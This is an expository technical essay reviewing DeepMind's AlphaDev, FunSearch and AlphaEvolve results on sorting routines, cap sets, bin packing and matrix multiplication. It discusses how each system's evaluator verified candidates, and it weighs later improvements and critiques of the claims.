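AlphaDev minimised the number of instructions in routines that sort a fixed number of items. Mankowitz and colleagues justified this by timing correct programs of different lengths. For three to seven items, the correlation between program length and running time was at least 0.98. For routines that sort a variable number of items, it fell to 0.65 for up to three items, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. One reason is that a program with jumps doesn't execute all its instructions on every input.

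The researchers therefore trained AlphaDev on measured running time for the variable-length routines. For each measurement, they ran the program on 10,000 random inputs and counted processor cycles. Other activity on a machine almost always makes a program slower, so they took the fifth percentile of 1,000 measurements instead of the average. They used ten machines during training and 100 for the final comparison.

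| Routine | Instructions, human benchmark | Instructions, AlphaDev | Change in time when optimised for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | |
| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | |
| Sort up to 3 | 33 | 21 | −3.9% |
| Sort up to 4 | 66 | 37 | −5.3% |
| Sort up to 5 | 115 | 63 | −5.8% |

The last column comes from separate runs, so the fastest programs are not necessarily the shortest. The variable-length routines are shorter largely because their structure changed. The human benchmark for up to four items checks the length of the list and calls a separate routine for each length. If the list has at least three items, AlphaDev's version sorts the first three, then inserts the fourth, if there is one, into its correct position.

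Mankowitz and colleagues also tried AlphaDev on a programming-contest problem. Its program had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but ran about 12 percent faster because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions. A reward for short programs would have steered the search away from this program.

### Adoption in the C++ library

DeepMind translated the routines for three, four and five items into C++, and the maintainers of LLVM's standard C++ library accepted them. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, this was the first change to these subroutines in over a decade. For five items, DeepMind used a 43-instruction routine because it gave a better C++ version than the 42-instruction one. Each compiler generates its own assembly from the C++, so the exhaustive tests of AlphaDev's assembly do not directly cover the code users run, though one can repeat the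 tests on the compiled version.

The headline speedups were up to 70 percent for sorting five items and about 1.7 percent for lists of more than 250,000. In the full results in the supplement, lists of 262,144 items showed anything from a 2.8 percent speedup, for 64-bit integers on an AMD processor, to a 1.2 percent slowdown, for floating-point numbers on an Intel processor. The 1.7 percent figure matches the result for 32-bit integers on an ARM processor.

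Most of the gain on short lists can't come from using fewer instructions. AlphaDev's routine for four items was no shorter than the human benchmark, yet the new library code was 57 to 75 percent faster than the old. Justine's C translation shows that this code consists of five ordinary compare-and-swap steps. Mankowitz and colleagues credit the improvement partly to the swap move and partly to code without branches. A branch makes the processor predict which instructions come next, and a wrong prediction slows it down. Conditional moves avoid the need to predict, and programmers had used them in sorting networks long before AlphaDev, so the 70 percent speedup mostly reflects how slow the library's old code was.

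Small sorting routines don't always speed up sorting, even when they have no branches. Removing them from Justine's own sorting program and using a simple insertion sort for short lists raised its speed from 255 to 275 megabytes a second on an Intel desktop processor. This informal test used a different program, so it does not contradict the LLVM measurements.

### VarInt and hashing

AlphaDev also produced a faster decoder for VarInt, a format that stores whole numbers in as few bytes as possible. The new version has 27 instructions instead of 31 and takes about a third of the time on single values. During the search, the evaluator checked it on 80 inputs chosen to cover common cases. The decoder reads up to five bytes and does arithmetic on them. The argument about orderings does not apply to programs that calculate with values, so these tests cover only a sample of the inputs the decoder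 must handle.

DeepMind's announcement of the work, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), reports a hash function that is 30 percent faster on inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. A hash function turns a piece of data, such as a user name, into a short code that tells the computer where to look for the related record. Google released the new function in its open-source library Abseil. The Nature paper mentions hashing only as a possible application, and suggests judging correctness by the number of collisions, where different inputs receive the same code. Collisions have to be counted on a sample of inputs, and the announcement gives no collision figures, so this result is harder to assess than the sorting routines.

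### Shorter and faster programs

The AlphaDev paper also claimed, based on a brute-force search through roughly 10³² programs, that no program for sorting three items has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023) gave two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. The first has 14 instructions and uses a loop to save space. The second has 15 instructions and no branches. It turns the results of three comparisons into a number, then looks that number up in a small table to find where each item belongs.

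The second program, as printed, works only for unsigned numbers, although its code declares them as signed. Its arithmetic uses the processor's carry flag, which treats −1 as the largest 32-bit number, so the program turns (−1, 0, 1) into (0, 1, −1). It would still pass a test on all 13 orderings of small positive numbers. Testing one input per ordering is enough only if the routine compares numbers as intended. AlphaDev's routines do, because their conditional moves take signs into account.

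The loop is still a valid counterexample, so the claim is false as written, but it seems to hold for programs that contain only moves, comparisons and conditional moves. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, searched such programs systematically, assuming one spare register and leaving out the loads and stores. The shortest program that could sort three items had 11 instructions. The shortest for four items had 20, and a two-week search ruled out 19. Adding one load and one store per item gives 17 and 28 instructions, the same as AlphaDev's totals.

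Neri also wrote a plain C++ routine that compiles to 18 instructions but ran faster than AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine. After subtracting the test's overhead, AlphaDev's routine took between 6 and 29 percent longer, depending on the compiler and processor. The comparison may favour Neri's version, because a compiler can rearrange C++ code to suit the surrounding program but has to leave hand-written assembly as it is. Still, it shows that the shorter of two programs isn't always faster when they differ by a single instruction, despite the near-perfect correlation between length and time. Neri thinks someone had very likely written this routine before.

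### How hard the trick was to find

Ullrich and Hack's program found a routine for sorting three items in 97 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, compared with the six minutes they cite for AlphaDev on DeepMind's specialised chips. For five items it took 11 minutes, compared with about 17 hours for AlphaDev. These fast runs discard unpromising partial programs, so they can miss the shortest solution. Using slower settings, Ullrich and Hack listed every 11-instruction program for three items that passed their tests. They found 5,602, most differing only in the order of instructions or the choice of registers.

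Their evaluator is weaker than AlphaDev's, however, because it tests only the six orderings without ties, on the grounds that the order of equal items doesn't matter. The faulty version of the swap move described above, with m > B, has 11 instructions, all of which they allow, and passes all six tests. The 5,602 must therefore include at least one program that loses a number when two items are equal. The proofs that no shorter program exists still hold, because any program that sorts every input also sorts the inputs without ties.

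Justine's account suggests that a patient programmer could make the discovery by deleting lines and checking whether the program still works. Mankowitz and colleagues' experiments partly support this. When they started a random search from a nearly optimal sorting program, it matched AlphaDev's instruction counts for three, four and five items with less computation. Without a starting program, it did not find the shortest routines. A language model shown the 18-instruction routine has a similar advantage, since it only needs to suggest removing one line. According to Ullrich and Hack, an ordinary compiler would not make the change because it would have to reason about the minimum and maximum of the values.

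The case for AlphaDev's novelty is therefore fairly weak for the three-item routine, but stronger for the variable-length routines, where the random search produced slower programs even with a good starting point. Whether the deletion is correct doesn't depend on who or what proposed it, and for three items anyone can check it by running 13 tests.

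## FunSearch: programs that build large cap sets

FunSearch, which DeepMind published in December 2023, uses evolutionary search with a language model instead of the trained game-playing networks of AlphaTensor and AlphaDev. Its best-known results are large cap sets, which a computer can check exactly. DeepMind also used it to write rules for packing items into bins, where the evaluator could only test each rule on sample problems.

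### Cap sets

A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, in a space where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic is modulo 3. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they sum to zero in every coordinate, which happens when their values in each coordinate are either all the same or all different. For example, (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0) are on a line because both coordinates run through all three values.

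In one dimension there are only three points, all on one line, so the largest cap set has two. In two dimensions, the four points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set, and no cap set has five. The maximum is 9 of the 27 points in three dimensions and 20 of the 81 points in four. Holden (2026), in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, gives the best sizes up to dimension 11:

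| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known cap set | 2 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 | 1,104 | 2,432 | 5,744 |

Only the values up to dimension 6 are proven maximums. From dimension 7 on, larger cap sets may exist.

### A priority function inside a fixed skeleton

The eight-dimensional space has 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the size of the search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰. FunSearch therefore searches for a program that generates the list of points, rather than for the list itself. This assumes that the best cap sets have enough structure for a short program to describe them.

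People write most of that program, a simple greedy algorithm that stays fixed and that Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the skeleton. It starts with an empty set and goes through all the points in order of priority, adding each one unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set. The language model writes only the priority function, which takes a point and returns a number.

The search starts with a function that gives every point the same priority. If the skeleton breaks ties by taking points in numerical order, it builds the set of all points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. It rejects every point that contains a 2, because such a point lies on a line with two points already chosen, as (2, 0) does with (0, 0) and (1, 0). In eight dimensions this gives 256 points, half the current record, and the language model has to find an ordering that produces a larger set.

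In principle, the skeleton can build any cap set if the function gives the highest priority to that set's members. In practice, the search can reach only the sets for which the model writes a suitable function. Romera-Paredes and colleagues accept this restriction because it focuses the model on the part that matters and leaves less code to get wrong.

### The loop

FunSearch keeps separate populations of programs, called islands, which all start with the same trivial priority function. To build a prompt, it picks an island at random and then two programs from it. Programs in an island that have identical scores on every test input form a group. FunSearch first picks a group, favouring high scores, and then a program from that group, favouring short ones. The grouping helps keep prompts varied when many programs in an island behave alike.

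The prompt labels the two functions `priority_v0` and `priority_v1` and ends with the header of an empty function, `priority_v2`, whose body the language model fills in. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a Google model that was fast rather than especially capable, because the method needs many samples.

The evaluator runs the new function inside the skeleton. If the run is valid and stays within the time and memory limits, the score is the size of the resulting cap set. FunSearch then adds the function to the island that supplied the prompt. When a run covers several dimensions, the evaluator combines the sizes into one score, for example by taking the mean.

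Every four hours, FunSearch deletes all programs from the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each of them with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This limits the computing time spent on islands that have stopped improving. A typical experiment used 15 processes to generate functions and 150 to evaluate them.

### Why a wrong program does no harm

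Most of the functions are useless, and some may rest on a mistaken idea about cap sets, but they don't lead the evaluator to accept an invalid set. The evaluator uses only the order in which a function ranks the points, and the skeleton checks every point for lines before adding it. A bad ordering therefore still gives a valid cap set, but a small one. Explanations that the model writes in the code's comments don't affect the score.

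The finished set is also a certificate that it is a cap set. For any two points x and y, the third point on their line is −(x + y), so the check is to confirm for every pair that this third point is not in the set. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs. Unlike AlphaDev's programs, a priority function is ordinary Python code and could in principle interfere with the code around it. But the check needs only the list of points, so anyone can repeat it without running the function.

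### 512 points in eight dimensions

Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points and was built by combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way. FunSearch found one with 512. Only 4 of 140 runs reached this size, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues report using on the order of a million samples for their results. One success is enough here because a single cap set of 512 points proves that the size is achievable, though such a low success rate would be a serious weakness in a method that had to be reliable.

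The winning function is short enough to read. It sets a point's priority partly by whether the same value appears at matching positions counted from the front and the back. Using this pattern, the researchers simplified the code by hand into an explicit construction and noticed that it resembled the Hill cap, the classical 112-point cap set in six dimensions.

Holden has since made the connection exact. His construction starts with two of the Hill cap's six coordinates, chosen so that both are zero in 16 of its points and at least one is nonzero in the other 96. It replaces these two coordinates with four new ones. This turns each of the 16 points into eight and each pair of opposite positions into eight, which quadruples the other 96 points, for a total of 16 × 8 + 96 × 4 = 512. A check of all 6,561 points in the space confirms that, after a linear change of coordinates, the result matches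 FunSearch's cap set exactly. A mathematician could therefore have built the set from well-known parts, but apparently nobody had.

### The bound for high dimensions

Mathematicians care more about how the maximum size grows with the dimension. Joining every point of one cap set to every point of another produces a cap set whose dimension is the sum of the original dimensions and whose size is the product of the original sizes. A cap set with cⁿ points in n dimensions therefore gives roughly cᴺ points in any large dimension N. The capacity is the largest growth rate c that cap sets can approach. The 512-point set gives a growth rate of only 2.181, less than the Hill cap's 2.196.

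The better lower bounds come from admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into larger ones. Each vector in an admissible set has n entries, and each entry (0, 1 or 2) selects one of three small sets. Three points from these small sets never add up to zero if one comes from each set, or if two come from set 0 and the third from set 1 or 2. A collection of vectors is admissible if all of them have the same number of non-zero entries, no two have their non-zero entries in exactly the same positions, and any three have some position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2 in some order. At that position the three selected points can't add up to zero, so points built from three different vectors never lie on a line.

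Like cap sets, admissible sets can be checked exactly, and FunSearch searched for them with the same greedy skeleton. Its first success was an admissible set of vectors with 12 entries, 7 of them non-zero. The set has one vector for each of the 792 ways to place the non-zero entries, and it raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed in the code that the function treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within any group left the admissible set unchanged.

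Romera-Paredes and colleagues report in their supplement that fewer than 1 percent of the full admissible sets of this kind have that symmetry, yet all three runs that found a full set found a symmetric one. The researchers then restricted the search to symmetric sets, which made larger problems feasible. A set of 3,003 vectors with 15 entries each gave a bound of 2.2194, and a set of 237,984 vectors with 24 entries each gave 2.2202. All 15 runs on the three problems improved on the old bound.

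Getting a bound from an admissible set takes a theorem and a calculation outside the evaluator. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that the FunSearch paper doesn't write out the calculation for its largest set. In *X-evolve* (2025), Zhai and colleagues obtained a bound of 2.2202 from an admissible set of the same size, which makes an error in that calculation unlikely. They also found an admissible set of 1,270,863 vectors with 27 entries each, which raised the bound to 2.2203.

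### Where the bounds stand now

The record in dimension 8 is still 512 points. In dimension 9, Holden's cap set has 1,104 points, beating the previous record of 1,082. It consists of three parallel layers with 512, 80 and 512 points, and both outer layers are copies of FunSearch's cap set.

The record for high dimensions has since been improved. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that joining copies of a single cap set can never reach the capacity. From any cap set A in n dimensions, they build one with r|A|²ʳ⁻² points in 2nr dimensions, for any whole number r. Joining 2r copies of A gives |A|²ʳ points in the same dimension, which is fewer when r exceeds |A|². The construction is not practical for breaking records, because it would improve the record of 2.2203 only in the 452nd decimal place.

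Larger gains followed within months. Naslund announced 2.22175 in September 2026, and in November Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proved a bound of 2.2292. Lu's improvement on the X-evolve figure is about four times as large as FunSearch's improvement on its predecessor. Lu's construction uses a different framework, in which the small building blocks may contain lines as long as the rules for combining them prevent lines in the final set. FunSearch was looking for better admissible sets, so it could not have found this construction. The best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.7551.

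### Bin packing: rules scored on samples

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next appears, using as few bins as possible overall. Two standard rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores the available bins, while the skeleton put each item into the highest-scoring bin.

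The evaluator can still count exactly how many bins a rule uses on a given list of items. But people want a rule for packing future lists, and testing it on a sample can't show exactly how it will do on them. Its score is only evidence about similar lists, so the rule has to be tested again when the items change.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved one rule on 20 lists of 120 items, with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100 and bins of capacity 150. They evolved another on five lists of 5,000 items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, which fits many real scheduling problems. They tested both rules on new lists. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum.

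| Test lists | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| OR1 (evenly spread sizes, shortest lists) | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| OR4 (evenly spread sizes, longest lists) | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 3.79 | 0.03 |

The rules did even better on long lists than on lists of the training length. To prepare for this test, the researchers had excluded any rule that used the number of bins in its formula, since such a rule might work only at one length. Each of ten repeated runs on the Weibull problem produced a rule that beat best fit. However, the test lists always had the same distribution of sizes as the training lists.

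Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested the rules more widely, on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall. FunSearch's main rule for evenly spread sizes came second among ten rules, and a second FunSearch rule from the same training data came eighth. The Weibull rule came last on every dataset. On average it used 113 percent more bins than the minimum, compared with about 6 percent for best fit. Retuning its constants improved this by less than 1 percent. But they confirmed that the Weibull rule was far better than best fit on new lists like its training lists.

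Herrmann and Pallez (2025) worked out why in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. Suppose a bin has 60 units left and an item of size 50 arrives. Best fit may use this bin and leave a gap of 10, which is wasted because no item is smaller than 20. FunSearch's rule for evenly spread item sizes uses a bin only if the remaining gap would be at most 7 or more than 21, so it passes over this one. This leaves more bins partly empty for a while, but later items can fill them well. With fewer than about 90 items, too many bins stay partly empty and best fit uses fewer bins.

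This probably also explains why the same rule did well in the wider test. Many of the other datasets have bins with a capacity of 1,000 or more, where gaps under 21 are rare. The rule gives all larger gaps the same score, so on those datasets it mostly behaves like first fit.

The Weibull rule uses a similar idea, but Herrmann and Pallez could discover this only by watching it pack items. It usually avoids leaving gaps smaller than about 20, a number that appears nowhere in its code. One line of the code subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, for no obvious reason. Herrmann and Pallez dispute the FunSearch paper's suggestion that such programs are easy to interpret, and they seem right about this one. Their objection doesn't apply to the admissible sets, where reading the code led to a better search.

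They then wrote a rule with only two thresholds, a and b. It puts an item in a bin if that leaves a gap of at most a or more than about b, and otherwise opens a new bin. Tuning the thresholds for each distribution took minutes on a laptop. The tuned rule used 0.71 percent fewer bins than FunSearch's rule on evenly spread sizes and 0.12 percent fewer on Weibull sizes. They concede that it may have helped to know in advance that best fit could be beaten.

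Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the bin-packing result shouldn't be called a "mathematical discovery", partly because they found no earlier work on these particular versions of the problem. Their objection to the label is fair, but the rules don't exploit the evaluator, because they do pack the intended kind of list more tightly. It would be wrong to treat them as better packing rules in general.

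### Davis's critique

Within a month of FunSearch's publication, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) that its contribution to mathematics was not unusually great, though he admitted to very limited knowledge of the field. His judgement has held up fairly well for the bound in high dimensions, while the 512-point set has lasted better than that bound. However, Hametner and Tyrrell, who work in the field, count FunSearch's bound among the real advances.

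Davis also argues that people did much of the work. They supplied the skeleton, the evaluator and the starting function, and Jordan Ellenberg, a cap-set expert on the team, recognised the symmetry. Davis gives Ellenberg 99.99 percent of the credit for that step. The language model was given only two functions and had to write a third in the same style. In Davis's view, even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability could not have used that ability there, because nobody would have told it what the problem was.

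In the FunSearch paper, Romera-Paredes and colleagues partly agree. They believe that the model makes little use of the problem's context, and describe it as a source of varied programs with the occasional interesting idea. Users can still give the model context by describing the problem in the code.

Their experiments also show that the model helped the search. They replaced it with random code edits, which they had tuned by hand with FunSearch's best programs in mind. On the problem with 3,003 vectors, these runs generated more than 50 million programs and never came within 240 vectors of the full set. With Codey, two of five runs found the full set, the fastest after about 1.7 million programs. According to figures Davis obtained from the team, that run started 1,161 vectors short and was 468 short after 840 programs. The model's general knowledge of how people write code seems to have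 been enough to make its changes far more useful than random ones.

The experiments support Davis's point about the skeleton. None of the five runs found the full set when the model had to write code that ordered all the vectors, instead of a function that scored one vector at a time. Davis is surprised that the team used only the simplest greedy algorithm and suggests trying others, such as a search that can also swap points. In *Greedy capsets*, Dawson, Shuvaev and Voloch (2025) studied an alternative that starts with the whole space and repeatedly removes the point that lies on the most remaining lines.

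Another disagreement concerns why the method works. Romera-Paredes and colleagues credit its bias toward short programs, which tend to produce symmetric and regular sets. Davis replies that there is little evidence that language models tend to write short code, but overlooks the selection step, which favours shorter programs whatever the model writes. Davis also notes, correctly, that a brute-force program of about 40 lines would find the true maximum in every dimension given unlimited time, but the time limit rules out such programs.

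Davis expected FunSearch to be among the least promising ways of applying AI to mathematics, because each use requires a fast evaluator, a graded score and a skeleton with one replaceable part. DeepMind later largely removed the last requirement in AlphaEvolve, which can rewrite whole programs instead of a single function.

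## AlphaEvolve: how it works and what it found in matrix multiplication

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch that can rewrite whole programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied it to more than 50 mathematical problems and to several of Google's own systems. Its best-known result is a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. The evaluator checked this result exactly, as AlphaTensor's did, but AlphaEvolve's candidates were programs of up to several hundred lines.

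### Fixed and evolvable code

The user supplies a complete program and marks each block that the system may change with special comments at its start and end. The initial code in these blocks can be crude, such as one-line functions that return a constant. The code outside the blocks stays fixed and connects the evolving parts, like FunSearch's skeleton.

The fixed code includes a function called `evaluate`, which runs the current version of the program and returns one or more scores. This function can be very short for mathematical problems. In a search for large graphs with a given property, for example, it calls the evolved code to produce a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size.

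The language model can't edit the scoring rules because `evaluate` lies outside the blocks. But evolved code could still interfere with them while it runs, since one part of a Python program can usually alter another. A safer evaluator takes only data from the evolved code, such as a list of numbers, and checks it in a separate process.

Users also decide what the evolved program should do. It can build an object directly, as FunSearch's evolved functions did, or search for the object within a fixed computing budget. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction works better for highly symmetric objects, because short programs can describe them, and that search works better for others. For matrix multiplication, they evolved a search program.

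### One round of the loop

In each round, the system draws one program to improve and several others as inspiration from a database of earlier programs, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. Users can add equations, code or whole research papers to the prompt. To vary the prompts, the system can choose at random between alternative wordings or have the language model suggest instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

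The language model replies with a list of edits, called a diff. Each edit contains an exact passage from the current program and its replacement, so the model can change one line of a long program without copying the rest. If the evolving code is very short, the model can rewrite it completely. Novikov and colleagues used two models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many suggestions quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally produced better ones.

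The system applies the edits and runs `evaluate` on the new program. A full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing time, so users can arrange the tests in a cascade of increasing difficulty. A candidate reaches the next stage only if it does well enough in all the earlier ones, and a program that crashes usually fails early, on a small version of the problem. A cascade may discard a program that would have done well later, but it can't accept an incorrect one as long as the final stage includes the full check.

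Novikov and colleagues found that optimising several scores often improved results even when only one of them mattered. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity. A program can more easily get a high grade it doesn't deserve from a model's judgement than from an exact check.

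AlphaEvolve then adds the program and its scores to the database. The database combines FunSearch's islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of only the best overall.

### Fewer samples, longer evaluations

The loop is so similar to FunSearch's that Davis gave up on a systematic review of AlphaEvolve after two days, because it would have repeated too much of the two papers and of the earlier FunSearch review. The main differences are in scale. This table follows the comparison that Novikov and colleagues give:

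| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Evaluating one candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Language model | small; larger ones did not help | stronger models help |
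| Prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, context and feedback |
| Scores to optimise | one | one or several |

A search that uses fewer samples can still need as much computing. Evaluating a thousand candidates for 100 hours each takes the same total time as evaluating a million for six minutes each. AlphaEvolve can evaluate each candidate for longer, which makes it practical to evolve programs that carry out long searches themselves.

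### Evolving an optimiser

As with AlphaTensor, an algorithm with R multiplications is a list of R rank-one tensors that add up to the multiplication tensor T. AlphaTensor chose these terms one at a time, while AlphaEvolve's programs adjust all of them together. For 4×4 matrices and 48 multiplications, each term has three lists of 16 numbers, which gives 2,304 unknowns. The program starts with random values, adds up the terms and measures how far the total is from T, a distance called the reconstruction loss. It then repeatedly adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss.

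AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimiser of this kind. Each candidate is a program that looks for decompositions, and `evaluate` runs it on several matrix sizes from several random starting points. One score is the lowest number of multiplications the program reached for each size. Another is the share of starting points that reached that number. If two optimisers both reach 49 multiplications, one from 1 starting point in 100 and the other from 20 in 100, they get the same first score. The second optimiser gets a higher second score, and it may also be more likely to reach 48.

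Novikov and colleagues show one optimiser that evolved through 15 successive changes. It adds random noise to the unknowns and even to its own copy of T, which helps it escape dead ends. It shrinks large values using a threshold that rises and falls every 2,000 steps. It also adds a penalty, which grows during the run, for entries far from integers or half-integers. The number of adjustable settings grew from 2 to 13. The starting program already used complex numbers, so the search did not introduce them.

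The evolved code contains what looks like a mistake. One penalty function measures how far the real and imaginary parts of an entry are from the nearest half-integer, but uses only the smaller distance. So the entry 0.5 + 0.3i gets no penalty from this function, although 0.3 is not a half-integer. Another penalty partly makes up for this, and the mistake can't make a wrong decomposition count as correct.

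The reconstruction loss is also part of the evolving code, so a candidate could redefine it to return zero for any list of numbers. This would not raise the candidate's score, which depends on the decompositions it finds and on a separate check that they are exact.

### Rounding before the check

The optimiser works with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so it may end with 0.99998 where the exact algorithm has 1. The evaluator therefore rounds every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer and checks that the rounded terms add up to T exactly. If any of the 4,096 equations for 4×4 matrices fails, the decomposition is rejected, however small its loss was before rounding. The check is still exact with half-integers, because doubling every entry makes them all integers, and the terms must then add up to 8T.

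A small example shows why accepting a nearly correct sum would be dangerous. Suppose the task is to compute a₁b₁ and a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ from the four numbers a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂. An exact method of the kind AlphaEvolve looks for needs three multiplications, but two are almost enough:

P = a₁b₁

Q = (a₁ + 0.001a₂)(b₁ + 0.001b₂)

1,000(Q − P) = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + 0.001a₂b₂

The only wrong coefficient is the last one, which should be 0. An evaluator that ignored errors below 0.01 would accept this method and report two multiplications as a new record. But if a₁ and b₁ are 1 and a₂ and b₂ are 1,000, the second answer should be 2,000 and the method gives 3,000. A stricter tolerance would not help, because replacing 0.001 with a smaller number and 1,000 with a correspondingly larger one can make the coefficient's error arbitrarily small. Rounding solves the problem because the 0.001 becomes 0, so Q equals P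 and the second answer is always 0.

Matrix multiplication has approximations of the same kind. For example, computing the product of a 2×2 and a 2×3 matrix exactly takes 11 multiplications, but there are 10-term approximations. A numerical optimiser is especially likely to find these, because the loss keeps falling as it approaches them. If the search had accepted errors within a tolerance, it would probably have rewarded optimisers for finding false algorithms.

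Rounding can make the evaluator reject a correct algorithm, for example one whose entries include 1/3 or √2. The search may then miss a discovery, but rounding never produces a false one. An exact check can also allow such numbers. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* poses the problem of finding a 47-multiplication algorithm and accepts exact fractions and numbers like √2. To use √2, a solver supplies the polynomial t² − 2 and writes the entries in terms of t, and the checker treats t² as 2. The checker rejects all floating-point numbers, so a solver has to write 1/2 instead of 0.5.

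### Fourteen improved sizes

AlphaEvolve improved the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes:

| Matrices | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 33 | 32 |
| 2×4 by 4×7 | 46 | 45 |
| 2×4 by 4×8 | 52 | 51 |
| 2×5 by 5×6 | 48 | 47 |
| 3×4 by 4×6 | 56 | 54 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 (complex) |
| 3×4 by 4×8 | 75 | 74 |
| 3×5 by 5×6 | 70 | 68 |
| 3×5 by 5×7 | 82 | 80 |
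| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 (complex) |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 62 | 61 |
| 4×4 by 4×7 | 87 | 85 |
| 4×4 by 4×8 | 98 | 96 (complex) |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |

The algorithms marked "complex" have complex coefficients, so their intermediate steps use complex arithmetic even for real matrices, though the answers are still exact. The 96-multiplication result follows from the 48-multiplication algorithm, which can be used twice after cutting the 4×8 matrix into two 4×4 matrices.

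AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known result for every size with dimensions up to 5. It equalled the records of 23 multiplications for 3×3 matrices and 93 for 5×5. Most of the results in the table came from starting with a simple program, but for some sizes Novikov and colleagues got better results by adding their own ideas to it.

### What "first since Strassen" covers

Novikov and colleagues call the 48-multiplication algorithm the first improvement on Strassen's in 56 years "in this setting", as does the announcement from Google DeepMind (2025). The setting has two conditions, and some earlier methods used fewer than 49 multiplications but met only one of them.

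The first condition is that the algorithm works in characteristic zero, meaning a number system where repeatedly adding 1 to itself never gives 0, such as the rational, real or complex numbers. This excludes AlphaTensor's algorithm with 47 multiplications, which works only in arithmetic modulo 2.

The second condition is that the algorithm works recursively, with blocks of a larger matrix in place of single numbers. cp4space's *Matrix multiplication update* had pointed out before AlphaEvolve that a little-known method by Winograd multiplies 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications. It relies on the identity

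a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but the last two products can be reused because a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second. Each of the 16 entries of the answer then needs two new multiplications, which makes 32. The four rows and four columns need two each, which adds 16, for a total of 48.

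Expanding the right-hand side gives b₂a₂ where the left-hand side has a₂b₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but usually not for matrices, so the method fails when the entries are blocks and can't reduce the exponent by recursion. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* describes a method of this type that uses even fewer multiplications. Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46, provided that one can divide by 2, and Rosowski later removed the divisions. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge such methods in a footnote, but a reader who sees only the headline could easily think that nobody had multiplied 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications before.

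AlphaEvolve's result may also not have been the first within this setting. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025), a follow-up to AlphaEvolve, mentions an earlier announcement of a similar result. This may be a reference to *Отыскание комплекснозначных решений уравнений Брента сведением к нелинейной задаче наименьших квадратов* (Kaporin, 2024), which used a numerical optimiser to look for complex solutions of the equations that define such algorithms.

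### From complex numbers to fractions

The original 48-multiplication algorithm was a poor choice for real matrices because it used complex numbers, and one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones. Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers by changing coordinates. For any invertible matrix V, the product AB equals (AV)(V⁻¹B), so transforming both matrices this way before multiplying them doesn't change the answer. Building such transformations into an algorithm changes its coefficients but not its number of multiplications.

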